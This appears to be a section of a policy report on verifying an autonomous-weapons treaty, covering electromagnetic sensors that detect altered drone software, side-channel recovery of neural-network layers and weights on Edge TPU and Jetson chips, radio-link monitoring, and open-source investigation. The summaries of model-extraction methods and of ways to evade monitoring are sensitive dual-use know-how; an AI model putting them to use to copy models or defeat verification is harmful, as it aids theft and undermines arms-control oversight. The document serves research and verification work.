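A processor stores numbers as bits, and flipping a bit between 0 and 1 takes a small pulse of current. Changing a stored number from 0100 to 0111 flips two bits, while changing it from 0100 to 1010 flips three and takes a slightly larger pulse. A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, so the field around the chip depends on the instructions it runs and the data it processes.

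The processor's clock makes these differences easier to receive. Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019), in *IDEA*, describe the processor as an inefficient and unintentional radio transmitter. The clock produces a steady wave, and the instructions make it stronger or weaker:

s(t) = A(t) cos(2πft + φ)

Here f is the clock frequency, φ is a fixed offset and A(t) is the changing strength, which carries the information. A receiver tuned to f can recover A(t) the way an AM radio recovers speech.

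To measure electromagnetic emissions, the inspector can hold a small coil, called a near-field probe, against the chip or point an antenna at it from a few metres away. To measure power, the inspector must put a sensor in the supply circuit. Khan and colleagues prefer electromagnetic emissions because they can be measured from a distance and usually carry more information per second. The receiver turns the signal into a *trace*, a long list of signal-strength readings, and a classifier program compares the trace with examples from known software.

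*CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) dates the use of such emissions to the Second World War. It credits Wim van Eck with the first paper on how outsiders could exploit them with equipment anyone can buy. The emissions are often called Van Eck radiation after him.

### Mittelsteadt's sensor

Mittelsteadt proposes fixing a "Van Eck radiation sensor" to a drone after an inspection, with the owner's consent. The sensor would build a "dictionary" of the patterns that the drone emits while running approved software. It would compare each new emission with the dictionary and alert inspectors to any unfamiliar pattern, so that they could examine the drone again. The sensor would never read the code, which Mittelsteadt considers its main advantage.

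He calls the sensor theoretical but the method scientifically grounded, because the IDEA study detected malware more than 99% of the time. The study supports a much narrower claim than his conclusion that a similar sensor could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt".

### What the IDEA study tested

Khan and colleagues built their dictionary by running trusted programs and cutting the signal into overlapping "words" of 32 readings. On one of their boards, each word covered 5 microseconds, or about 250 clock cycles. To check a device, they replaced each piece of its signal with the closest word in the dictionary and measured how badly the result fitted:

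error = average of (measured reading − closest match)² over 256 readings

An error above a set threshold triggered an alarm. Because the method needs no examples of malware, it would suit inspectors, who cannot know in advance what forbidden software will look like.

| Device | Receiver | Change to the software | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmable chip running small test programs | Antenna at 1, 2 and 3 metres | Code for a network attack, ransomware, or an edited program | AUC of 97.9% to 99.8%, lowest at 3 metres |
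| Arduino Uno running a syringe pump, a soldering iron and a robotic arm | Magnetic probe | A hijacked program, two added lines of code, or an altered motor library | No errors in 25 normal and 25 altered runs of each |
| Small Linux computer | Not specified | Pieces of another program's signal, inserted afterwards | AUC of 99.8% for changes of about 800 instructions |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run has a larger error than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 50%. The share of altered runs that the detector catches depends on how many false alarms the user accepts, so an AUC of 99% doesn't mean that it catches 99% of them.

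The edited program is the closest match to a drone with altered firmware. Catching every edited run meant accepting false alarms in up to 1% of normal runs for two of the test programs and up to 12% for the third. The tests also included only 22 edited runs, compared with 402 runs containing the other malware. The perfect Arduino results are less conclusive than they look, since a detector with a 4% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 75 normal runs.

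None of these devices had an AI chip, ran a neural network or flew. The Arduino's processor runs at 16 megahertz. Khan and colleagues leave multi-core processors, which most drone computers have, to future research.

A practical sensor would also have to work on drones other than the one that supplied the dictionary. *Utilizing electromagnetic emanations for out-of-band* describes a similar test on industrial controllers. The researchers trained a detector on one set of modules and tested it on another, using 16 copies in total and recordings made months apart. The detector caught all the unknown code and was 98% accurate overall, so all its errors were false alarms.

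### Changes that a sensor could miss

A sensor of this kind can detect software only while it is running. If the owner loads an autonomous mode onto a drone and leaves it switched off, the emissions stay the same. The drone would already count as an autonomous weapon under the Geneva experts' understanding, but the sensor might not raise an alarm until the drone attacked.

Small changes could also go undetected. The shortest insertion that Khan and colleagues could reliably detect on the programmable chip was about 200 instructions. A routine that ranks the targets in every camera frame would probably be longer than that, but a changed setting would not. A retrained model is even harder to detect if only its weights differ, because the processor performs the same operations in the same order. The sensor might not detect that a drone now recognises people instead of lorries.

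Khan and colleagues also assume that the reference recordings come from a clean device. Under a treaty, the owner would supply that device and could run target-selection software in the background while inspectors made the recordings. The sensor would then accept the forbidden pattern as normal. To prevent this, inspectors would have to examine the firmware before recording anything. The sensor could therefore extend a firmware inspection but not replace it.

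### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a country has 1,000 drones and has altered one of them. Inspectors use a sensor that detects 99% of altered drones and gives a false alarm for 1% of unaltered ones. The expected number of alarms is:

- altered drones: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- unaltered drones: 999 × 0.01 = 9.99

The probability that a given alarm is right is therefore:

0.99 / (0.99 + 9.99) = 0.09, or 9%

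Even though the sensor is right 99% of the time, inspectors would flag about ten compliant drones for each violating one, because compliant drones are so much more common. In the table, the detection rate stays at 99% while the other numbers vary.

| Altered drones in 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Altered drones flagged | Innocent drones flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
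| 1 | 12% | 1 | 120 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 9 | 92% |

The last row is the most encouraging for a treaty. By Nitze's standard, inspectors mainly need to catch violations large enough to matter militarily. A state that altered a tenth of its fleet would cause about 108 alarms instead of the usual ten, so inspectors could detect the violation from the number of alarms even if no single alarm proved it.

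Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse. If the 1% false-alarm rate applies to each flight and errors are independent, a compliant drone has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in 100 flights. A sensor that checked every flight would need a far lower error rate than one used at an annual inspection.

Repeating the test after an alarm helps if the errors are random. In the original example, a second alarm from the same drone would be right about 91% of the time. But if a worn component caused the first alarm, it would probably cause another false alarm when the test was repeated. Inspectors would do better to follow an alarm with a different kind of check, such as reading the firmware.

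Lawful updates are likely to cause the most false alarms. A new version of the navigation software could change the emissions of every drone that receives it, triggering alarms for all of them on the same day. As with hashes, inspectors would have to repeat their work for each version, unless the sensor monitored only a separate checkpoint chip.

### Identifying the layers of an unknown model

Later experiments show that emissions are more useful for identifying neural networks than Mittelsteadt thought. He considered emissions too imprecise to identify an algorithm, because a computer runs several programs at once and their signals mix. But a typical image-recognition network runs the same layers in the same order for every picture, and each layer produces a recognisable section of the recorded signal.

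Measuring emissions could help an examiner study a captured drone with encrypted storage. The device runs the decrypted model, so its emissions depend on the real weights even when nobody can read the memory chip. The measurements could also help with models compiled for a Jetson's graphics processor, which the decompiler DnD cannot recover.

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, identified models on Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip for cameras and similar devices. Their method works through the model one layer at a time:

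1. Record a trace while the unknown model processes random input.
2. Build a test model for each of about 5,500 possible first layers, which differ in type, filter size and other settings.
3. Run each test model on the same device and record its trace.
4. Choose the first layer whose trace best matches the start of the unknown one.
5. Keep that layer and repeat the process for the next.

The order matters because a layer's signal depends on how much data the previous layers pass to it. Each layer takes about three hours, so a model with 28 layers takes three and a half days and one with 242 layers takes a month. Across 18 published models, the researchers recovered an average of 99.91% of the settings, with no mistakes on the three object detectors.

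Knowing the layers would help an inspector check the claim that a drone holds a target-recognition model, because an object detector has a different structure from a network that only estimates depth or position. The layers would not show what the detector looks for. In one model, Kurian and colleagues inferred that a layer had 963 outputs when it had 965. With an error of that size in a classifier's last layer, an inspector would still learn roughly how many categories the model has, but not whether one of them is "person".

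The researchers could also install their own software on the board and run test models. An inspector might get the owner's permission to do this, but an examiner with a locked drone would need an identical board. That board is easy to buy for weapons that use commercial modules such as the Jetson.

### Recovering the weights

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered individual weights from two Nvidia Jetson modules. Their method exploits the way a processor builds up a sum of products one step at a time:

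new sum = old sum + weight × input

Suppose the old sum is 4 and the input is 3. If the weight is 1, the new sum is 7 and the stored number changes from 0100 to 0111, which flips two bits. If the weight is 2, the new sum is 10 and three bits flip. The examiner predicts the number of flips for every possible weight, repeats the measurement with many inputs, and chooses the weight whose predictions best match the measured signal strength. Thousands of other calculations add noise, so the examiner needs a very large number of traces.

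A later study, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), reduced that number by modelling the 32 calculations that a graphics processor performs together. It also extended the method to Tensor Cores, the circuits that newer Nvidia chips use for most neural-network arithmetic.

Ordinary processors also leak information through their emissions, and some Russian drones use one, a Raspberry Pi, to steer their final attack. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, ran a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5. The model's 16 main blocks were clearly visible in the trace of the device's emissions, and a classifier could identify which of 50 words the model had just produced. An inspector might therefore be able to detect a neural network on a drone that has no AI chip.

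| Target | Position of the probe | Measurements | What the researchers recovered | What they needed beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge TPU (Kurian and colleagues) | On the chip, with fan and heat sink removed | One trace for each of about 5,500 candidates per layer | Layer settings of 18 models, but no weights | Ability to run their own models on the device |
| Jetson Nano (BarraCUDA) | Between two capacitors near the chip, with heat sink removed | Up to 20 million, over 10 days | 9,564 values from two layers | The model's structure and the inputs |
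| Jetson Orin Nano (BarraCUDA) | Between three capacitors near the chip, with heat sink removed | Up to 3 million, over about a day | 316 values from one layer | The structure and control of the inputs |
| Jetson Orin Nano (Kraken) | On or near the exposed chip | Typically 100,000 to 300,000, and about 10,000 in one case | All 288 weights of one layer in a small network | The structure and control of the inputs |
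| Raspberry Pi 5 (Alhalawani and colleagues) | Under the circuit board, beneath the processor | 120,750 for training and testing | The right word 97.2% of the time | An identical device running the same model |

These experiments did not come close to copying a whole target detector. On the Orin Nano, BarraCUDA's attack needed about five minutes of computing per weight after the traces were collected. At that rate, extracting the 2.6 million weights of YOLO11n would take one computer about 25 years, or a hundred computers three months. Deeper layers would take longer because each measured sum depends on four unknown weights at once. BarraCUDA says that a full extraction was beyond its researchers' computing resources but not beyond a state's.

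An inspector rarely needs the weights, however. The layers are more useful for deciding whether a drone has a detector, and recovering them takes far fewer measurements.

### Measuring from across a room

A drone's owner may object to removing a heat sink. ModelSpy, developed by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, identifies a neural network's layers from the emissions of a graphics processor several metres away. AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed* reports that it worked at up to 6 metres or through a wall, on five types of processor. It identified the layer structure with up to 97.6% accuracy, according to Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*, and the antenna fitted in a backpack.

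Weights are harder to measure at a distance. Kraken reports signs that emissions from a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090, depended on a model's weights. The measurements were taken at 25 centimetres, and at 100 centimetres through glass, but the paper describes this part of the work as exploratory.

Measuring emissions with an antenna in the hangar would be less intrusive than putting a probe inside the drone's casing. But a drone running on a Jetson module would probably emit a weaker signal than a desktop card like the RTX 4090, because the module uses a few tens of watts at most and the card uses hundreds. The drone's metal parts and neighbouring aircraft would also make the signal harder to receive.

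### Noise, ageing and shielding

All these results come from laboratories, and nobody appears to have published a field trial on a weapon. The researchers usually knew exactly when the calculation started and could repeat it as often as they liked. Alhalawani and colleagues also held the processor at a fixed speed, which a working drone might not do.

Khan and colleagues added noise to their recordings to test its effect. With a signal 100 times as powerful as the noise, the AUC was 99.6%. At 10 times it was 95.2%, and at about three times it fell to 67.4%, which is not far above guessing. A receiver can filter out interference at other frequencies, but a flying drone has motors and radio transmitters close to the processor. Mittelsteadt warns that power lines and radar jammers could also disturb the sensor. A sensor trained in a quiet hangar might therefore raise false alarms in combat.

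Components also change as they age. The industrial controllers gave consistent results over several months, but large military drones stay in service for decades. Inspectors could record the dictionary again at each visit, but they would have to check the firmware each time, because otherwise they would accept any alteration the owner had already made as normal.

A metal enclosure is a simple way to block the measurement because it weakens the emissions, and an owner can honestly say that it protects the electronics from jamming. Designers can also shuffle the order of the multiplications, add dummy operations or run other programs at the same time, though this slows the device. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about retrofitting side-channel protection to Edge TPUs. As with encryption, inspectors could not treat these defences as signs of cheating. The treaty would have to let them place the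 sensor inside the shield and switch the other defences off during a test.

The device also has to be switched on and running the relevant software, which rules out most wreckage. In an inspection by consent, the owner could run only the permitted mode, so the inspectors would have to choose the test. They could, for example, show the camera pictures of lorries and empty roads and check whether the drone's processor reacts differently. A difference would suggest that some system on board responds to lorries, though that system might only draw boxes around them on the operator's screen.

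Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) point out in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that new kinds of AI chip reach the market before anyone fully understands how they leak information. A treaty organisation would need a laboratory to study each new kind before inspectors could interpret its emissions.

### Sensors that can steal a model

An inspecting state with a sensor good enough to identify a model can also use it to copy parts of that model, and Wu and colleagues showed how much a recovered model helps an attacker fool the original. Emissions can also reveal what a drone's camera captures. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images from the emissions of an Edge TPU processing them. On a weapon, such emissions could expose the camera's quality or a target's location.

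Making the sensor less precise would reduce the danger. The BarraCUDA experiments needed at least 5 billion readings per second to reveal the weights, while the IDEA dictionary used about 6.4 million. A slow receiver might therefore detect a change without being able to copy the model. This is not guaranteed, because Kraken found signs of the weights with a receiver that took only 4 million readings per second, after tuning it to the processor's clock. A safer design would also process the signal inside a sealed sensor and report only whether it matched the dictionary, but the owner and the inspectors would then both have to trust the sensor.

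States whose attack drones regularly fall into enemy hands already face this risk without a treaty, since a captor with a working drone can take as many measurements as it likes. For a large drone that rarely leaves its owner's control, a sensor inside the casing would create a new way for others to extract the model.

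## Monitoring radio links and behaviour in the field

A processor's unintended emissions are hard to pick up beyond a few metres, but a drone's radio has to reach an operator kilometres away, and anyone within range can receive its signal. An observer can therefore collect evidence about a weapon without touching it or asking its owner. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly checked parts of their missile treaties by listening to radio signals from each other's test flights.

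### Missile telemetry

During a test flight, instruments inside a missile measure its acceleration and temperatures and record when its stages separate. The missile broadcasts these readings, called *telemetry*, to receivers on the ground or at sea (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, *New START Treaty and Telemetry*, 2010).

The other side could record the broadcasts too. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) describes the ground stations, ships and aircraft that the US National Security Agency and the armed forces used to do so. One station stood on Shemya Island in Alaska, within reach of the Kamchatka peninsula, where Soviet test missiles came down. Analysts then had to match each signal to a test and work out which channel carried which measurement, since a stream of numbers could represent acceleration or fuel tank pressure.

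Telemetry helped the listeners estimate how much weight a missile could deliver. It also showed how often the missile manoeuvred to release a warhead, and therefore how many warheads it might carry. A state could hide all this by encrypting the broadcast, so three treaties on long-range nuclear weapons dealt with the problem:

| Treaty | Rule on telemetry |
| --- | --- |
| SALT II (1979) | Encryption allowed, unless it impeded verification |
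| START (1991) | All readings broadcast without encryption on almost every test flight, and recordings exchanged |
| New START (2010) | No general ban on encryption; recordings exchanged for up to five launches a year |

The SALT II rule on encrypting telemetry was too vague. The treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, forbids encryption "whenever such denial impedes verification". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the treaty did not specify which data the other side needed, so the country conducting the test decided for itself. When President Reagan abandoned the agreement in 1986, he cited encrypted telemetry among the Soviet violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

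START closed the gaps by banning encryption, jamming, narrow-beam broadcasts that only the owner's receivers could catch, and storing the data in a capsule for recovery after the flight. The two sides also exchanged the information needed to interpret the recordings.

New START did not limit the weight that missiles could deliver, so the parties no longer needed telemetry to check compliance and exchanged a little of it to promote openness. Russia had resisted even that, arguing that it was developing new missiles while the United States was only testing old ones. The exchange was also easy to stop. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States began withholding its telemetry in June 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

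A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise require some signals to stay readable during tests and exercises, which is where the missile treaties applied such a rule. It would hardly suit combat, because an enemy who could read a drone's video would learn what its operator was looking at. During a notified exercise, for example, each drone could broadcast a short unencrypted message when it received an order and another when it fired. The control station could sign the order digitally and still leave its text readable. Negotiators could exempt video, much as New START exempted data from the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads, according to the treaty annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense. Nobody appears to have proposed such a rule for drones in any detail, and the messages would show only how a drone behaved while its owner knew others were listening.

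### What an observer can learn from an encrypted link

In combat, an observer has to work with encrypted signals. A remotely operated drone usually exchanges two streams of data with its operator. The operator sends commands in short packets, and the drone sends back video and status reports, which use far more bandwidth. Without decrypting either stream, an observer can record when each was active, how strong it was and which direction it came from.

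The simplest method is to measure the power in each radio channel and compare it with the normal background. This can be misleading, as Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026) found in tests on three consumer drones, reported in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*. They trained a detector to distinguish a drone linked to its controller from background signals such as Wi-Fi, and it was right in 79 of 80 scans. But when they switched on the controllers and left the drones off, the detector reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 scans.

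Retraining the detector on controller signals solved the problem for two of the drones, which produced extra signals once they were linked. With the third, a DJI Phantom 3, the detector reported a link in 70% of scans whether or not a drone was linked. A state could exploit these false reports by leaving a few controllers switched on near an attack by autonomous drones. When the researchers made the detector more cautious, it confirmed only 40% of the real links across all three drones. They also worked indoors, about two metres from the equipment.

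*Direction finding* gives stronger evidence, because it can show whether a signal came from the drone or from somewhere on the ground. A simple direction finder has two antennas side by side. Unless the signal arrives from straight ahead, it reaches one antenna slightly before the other, and the receiver measures the delay as a phase difference, Δφ:

sin θ = (Δφ / 360°) × (λ / d)

Here θ is the angle from straight ahead, λ is the wavelength and d is the distance between the antennas. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 cm. If the antennas are 6.25 cm apart and the phase difference is 90°, sin θ is 0.5 and the signal comes from 30° to one side. A second station some distance away measures the signal's angle from its own position, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. An error of 2° shifts a line by 350 metres at a distance of 10 km, so the observer might be able to tell which village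 the operator is in, but not which house.

With several drones in the air, the observer also has to work out which signal belongs to which drone. *URANUS* (2022) describes combining direction finders with radar, which supplies each object's position and movement. Radar is essential for studying silent drones because, as *Comparative Analysis of Radar Cross Section Based UAV Classification Techniques* (2021) points out, it can detect a drone that has no communication link.

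*Traffic analysis* uses the size and timing of encrypted packets. In *Machine Learning-Based Delay-Aware UAV Detection and Operation Mode Identification*, Alipour-Fanid, Dabaghchian and colleagues (2019) recorded the Wi-Fi traffic of consumer drones and trained classifiers on those two features. The classifiers could tell what a drone was doing, such as waiting, hovering or flying forward, with 88.5% to 98.2% accuracy. The method worked up to 70 metres away, or 40 metres with obstacles in the way. The researchers note that it fails against a drone that needs no ground station.

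Ideally, an observer would see a distinctive packet sent to the drone just before it fired, but an army can easily prevent this by sending packets of equal length at a constant rate. If the control station sends 50 a second, an order to fire takes the place of a steering command, and the encrypted traffic looks the same.

### How far away a link can be heard

Radio engineers measure power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten, so one watt is 30 dBm. In free space, with nothing to block or reflect the signal, the loss between two simple antennas that favour no direction is:

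loss = 32.4 + 20 log₁₀(frequency in MHz) + 20 log₁₀(distance in km)

For 2.4 GHz and 10 km, this gives 32.4 + 67.6 + 20 = 120 decibels. A one-watt signal therefore arrives at 30 − 120 = −90 dBm.

The observer has to pick it out from the receiver's own noise. Heat produces noise of −174 dBm for every hertz of bandwidth. A receiver listening to a 20 MHz channel collects 20 million times as much, which adds 73 decibels, and its imperfect electronics add about 5 more:

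noise = −174 + 73 + 5 = −96 dBm

The signal is thus 6 decibels, or four times, stronger than the noise. That is enough to detect it, with little to spare.

| Situation | Signal | Compared with the noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One watt at 10 km in free space | −90 dBm | 6 dB above |
| The same at 20 km | −96 dBm | equal |
| A tenth of a watt at 10 km | −100 dBm | 4 dB below |
| Receiver with a 20 dB directional antenna | −70 dBm | 26 dB above |
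| Transmitter's antenna sends 20 dB less towards the observer | −110 dBm | 14 dB below |
| Both antennas two metres above flat ground | −118 dBm | 22 dB below |

A receiver can detect a signal somewhat below the noise by averaging over a longer time, so these limits are not sharp. A directional antenna on the receiver helps a great deal, but it is hard to aim if the observer does not know where the drone is.

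In the last row of the table, the wave reflected from the ground almost cancels the direct one. Woods and hills can weaken the signal just as much. The Earth's curvature also limits range. A receiver on a 20-metre mast can pick up signals from a drone flying at 100 metres from up to about 60 km away, but it can pick up an operator whose antenna is two metres above the ground from only about 24 km. An observer is therefore much more likely to pick up a drone's video than the operator's commands, although the commands are better evidence that a human was involved.

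### Reactions too fast for a human

Kallenborn and Altmann both suggest looking at what weapons do as well as their signals. Altmann expects remote control to add seconds of delay for communication and perhaps minutes for human thought, while an autonomous weapon could react within a fraction of a second. Kallenborn thinks suitable sensors could record the difference.

Even a person waiting for a signal takes about a quarter of a second to press a button, and a digital video link might add a tenth of a second. If the link runs through a geostationary satellite, the picture takes 0.24 seconds to arrive and the command takes as long to return, bringing the total to more than 0.8 seconds. A drone that repeatedly fired 0.1 seconds after its targets came into view would be firing too soon for a person to have reacted to them.

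Reaction time is hard to measure because an observer may not know when the operator first saw the target. The observer may see a lorry leave a wood and the drone fire almost at once, but another aircraft could have shown the lorry to the operator a minute earlier. A fast reaction may also have nothing to do with choosing a target, as when software makes the drone dodge incoming fire. A programmer can also easily disguise an autonomous weapon by making it wait two seconds before it fires. A very fast attack is therefore a reason to investigate, but inspectors can infer almost nothing from a slow one about whether a person or software ordered it.

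### More drones than operators could direct

Kallenborn thinks it unlikely that each drone has its own operator when hundreds attack together. The main alternative to autonomy, he says, is that the drones follow GPS routes programmed before take-off. He suggests telling the two apart by watching whether the drones adapt to events. If a lorry drives away after the launch, for example, a drone on a preset route will still hit the place where the lorry was parked.

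Altmann's sign is the number of sub-swarms that move independently. This is a better measure than the total number of machines, because one person can steer a large group. In *Auto-HSI* (2026), operators directed 50 simulated ground robots through a maze and split them into two groups to score two goals at once. The experiment covered only 18 trials and involved no choice of targets, but it shows that 50 machines do not necessarily have 50 operators.

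Suppose radar shows 40 groups of drones manoeuvring independently. If one operator can direct two groups, the attacker needs at least 20 operators. Suppose instead that 50 drones switch to 50 different vehicles within 20 seconds. If an operator takes two seconds to choose each target, one operator could make ten of the choices, so the attacker needs at least five operators. An army that flies hundreds of drones at once could plausibly have either number of operators.

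Counting transmitters does not show how many operators there were, because twenty people in a distant office can send commands by cable to a single transmitter near the front. Software also keeps raising the number of drones one person can direct, so a treaty organisation would have to revise its threshold regularly.

### Can a flight path show who is flying?

People and software fly drones differently. *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2021) reports that an automatic racing drone beat human pilots and flew more consistently, since software can repeat a calculated path almost exactly. *Race Against the Machine* (2023), a set of recordings of piloted and automatic racing drones, also shows more variation in the human flights. In *Drone Pilot Identification by Classifying Radio-Control Signals*, researchers captured the signals that 20 trained pilots sent to a drone and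 used machine learning to identify which pilot was flying. Human control evidently leaves a recognisable pattern, although encryption would hide the movements of the control sticks.

None of these experiments measures how often an inspector would be wrong in judging, from a distance, whether an unfamiliar drone is under human or automatic control. Nobody appears to have published that error rate for armed drones. Racing drones repeat the same course under precise measurement, while an attack drone makes one approach, often in wind and under fire.

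Even a perfect test would show only whether a human or software was steering, not which of them chose the target. A human may choose a target and leave the approach to an autopilot, as may happen with the Geran-4 drones that attack grain ships. The flight would then look automatic from the moment the operator marked the ship. Software could also choose the target and show a human pilot where to fly.

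### Watching what happens when the link fails

When armies jam drones to protect themselves, they also roughly test whether the drones are autonomous. If a drone crashes, circles or flies home, it probably needed its radio link. If it continues towards a lorry it was already approaching, the operator may have marked the lorry before the jamming began. The strongest sign of autonomy is a drone that loses its link, abandons a destroyed target and then attacks a different, moving vehicle.

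This test works only if the jamming blocks the operator's commands, but the observer cannot see what the drone receives. If an operator 5 km from the drone and a jammer 1 km away use the same power and similar antennas, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 14 decibels stronger than the operator's. A radio that spreads its signal over a wide band can still recover commands through interference that strong, because the drone knows the spreading pattern and the jammer does not. The operator might therefore have chosen the second vehicle despite the jamming.

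### Silent drones with human operators

A drone may be under human control even when an observer detects no radio link, so the lack of a signal does not prove that it is autonomous. The war in Ukraine has shown several reasons for this, the most important being control by optical fibre. The drone carries a spool of glass fibre thinner than a fishing line and unwinds it in flight. Video and commands travel along the fibre as light, so there is no radio signal to detect or jam. In 2025 and 2026 both armies used many such drones, often with 10 to 20 km of fibre.

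A fibre-controlled drone is silent, flies through jamming and can attack a moving vehicle that its operator has only just noticed. From a distance it shows most of the expected signs of autonomy while being under closer human control than many radio drones. The physical evidence is much clearer, because the fibre lies across the fields afterwards and the wreckage contains the spool. There are other innocent explanations for silence:

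| Explanation | Who chose the target | What might reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optical fibre | The operator | A spool in the wreckage or fibre on the ground |
| Preset route | Whoever entered the coordinates | A stored flight plan, or a hit where the target used to be |
| Relay on another drone | The operator | A second aircraft, with signals from an unexpected direction |
| Mobile phone network | The operator | A SIM card, or the network's connection records |
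| Radio that is hard to detect | The operator | The radio itself, if it survives |
| Jamming | The operator, if the choice came before the link failed | Flight logs |

An operator can control the Russian V2U drone through a Ukrainian mobile network, so its signal resembles that of an ordinary phone. The defender may have an advantage, because the network belongs to its own companies. Upadhyay and colleagues mention research on detecting drones by the way they switch between phone masts. The modem in the Gerbera, another Russian drone, can link several drones into a network, so the nearest transmitter may be another drone, with the operator much farther away.

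Some radios are designed to be hard to detect. A 0.1-watt signal spread over 100 MHz reaches a receiver 10 km away at −100 dBm, while the noise in a receiver with that bandwidth is about −89 dBm. The signal is 11 decibels below the noise, so an observer who doesn't know the spreading pattern could easily miss it.

The best evidence that a drone received no orders is the lack of any means to receive them. Kallenborn regards a recovered drone without any capacity for remote input as strong evidence of autonomy. The Molniya drones without antennas nearly met this standard, but an examiner would also have to rule out a fibre connector and a preset route.

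### Live links without human decisions

Conversely, a live link does not show that a human is making the decisions, because radio equipment transmits whether or not anyone is using it. *PiNcH* (2019) recorded a 3DR Solo drone's controller broadcasting a 289-byte packet every tenth of a second, both when the drone was flying and when it was on the ground.

Automatic flight can even depend on heavy radio traffic. During the automatic flights in *Race Against the Machine*, a camera system tracked the drone and sent its position to the flight software over Wi-Fi 275 times a second. Someone monitoring radio signals outside the hall would have detected constant traffic, although no human was steering. An autonomous weapon might similarly send video home so that its owner could assess the damage, and a computer on the ground might send replies.

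A radio link shows that a human could have intervened, provided someone was watching. Direction finding can also show that the other end of the link was at a known control post, but neither finding proves that a person chose the target.

### Why states rarely publish intercepted signals

The state with the best recording of an attack may refuse to share it, because publishing an intercepted signal reveals which frequencies the state monitors and sometimes where its receivers are. An enemy engineer who knows the transmitter's power can use the loss formula above to estimate how close the receiver was, or how good its antenna must be. The enemy can then change frequencies or bomb the receiver site.

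Intercepted conversations are even more sensitive. Kallenborn suggests that states may intercept orders to use autonomous weapons, or discussions of plans to use them. An order to launch drones in autonomous mode would be far better evidence than packet timing, but releasing it could reveal that the state had broken a code, and the state would lose the source within days.

Even the missile treaties, under which each side gave the other its own data, restricted publication of that data. An annex to START, the U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, barred each party from publishing the other's telemetry without agreement.

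Published intercepts would also be hard to believe, because an engineer with a signal generator can convincingly fake a digital radio recording. Matching recordings from two states that are not allies would be more credible, but two such states are unlikely to both have receivers in range of the same attack.

Nuclear inspections offer a partial solution. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how intelligence agencies voluntarily pass tips about secret facilities to international inspectors, who then investigate the suspected sites themselves. A state could likewise tell a treaty organisation in confidence that a group of drones had attacked without any detectable link. The organisation could then ask the drones' owner for the sealed records of that attack and look for the operator's order, without having to publish the tip or even trust it.

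## Gathering evidence from open sources

Because states seldom publish what they intercept, journalists, researchers and governments without listening stations mostly rely on public material. This includes combat footage, armies' public tenders for weapons, company advertisements and pictures posted by soldiers. An investigator can study all of this without the owner's permission, but often nobody has checked it, and some of the people who publish it want to mislead.

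The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is the closest thing to a standard for this work. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley wrote it for people who investigate war crimes and human rights violations, and the final edition followed in 2022. It divides an investigation into online searching, a first assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis, and investigators repeat the cycle as findings raise new questions.

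### Investigating one claim

For an alleged autonomous attack, an investigator could adapt the protocol like this:

1. **Frame the claim.** "This army uses killer robots" is too vague to test. "The drone that hit this warehouse on 4 May chose its target without an operator" is specific enough.
2. **Collect the material.** For evidence that may go to court, the protocol's minimum is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. Violent videos come first, because platforms are likely to remove them.
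3. **Preserve the original.** Hash each file on capture, store one copy untouched and work on duplicates.
4. **Establish the place and date.** Match buildings and hills to maps, and use shadows and weather to work out when someone filmed the scene.
5. **Find an independent second source.** A newspaper that repeats another newspaper does not count.
6. **Grade the confidence.** *High* could mean physical evidence or original records that an unconnected source confirms, *moderate* one good source, and *low* a claim that fits the evidence no better than its rivals do.
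7. **Record what would refute the finding.** For the warehouse, that might be a recording of an operator marking it. It is best to write this down before searching, so that the investigator looks for it too.

Shadows can give a surprisingly exact time. If a 6-metre lamp post casts a 6-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is 45° above the horizon. The time then follows from:

sin a = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos h

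Here a is the sun's angle above the horizon, φ is the latitude and δ is the sun's angle north of the equator on that date. The unknown, h, is the sun's distance from its midday position, which changes by 15° an hour. In Tripoli (φ = 32.9°) on 27 March (δ = 2.8°), h comes to about 36°, so the time was roughly 2 hours 20 minutes before or after solar noon, and the shadow's direction shows which. A 10% error in the shadow's length shifts the result by about 15 minutes. The estimate is often accurate enough for a treaty organisation to identify which sealed attack record to request.

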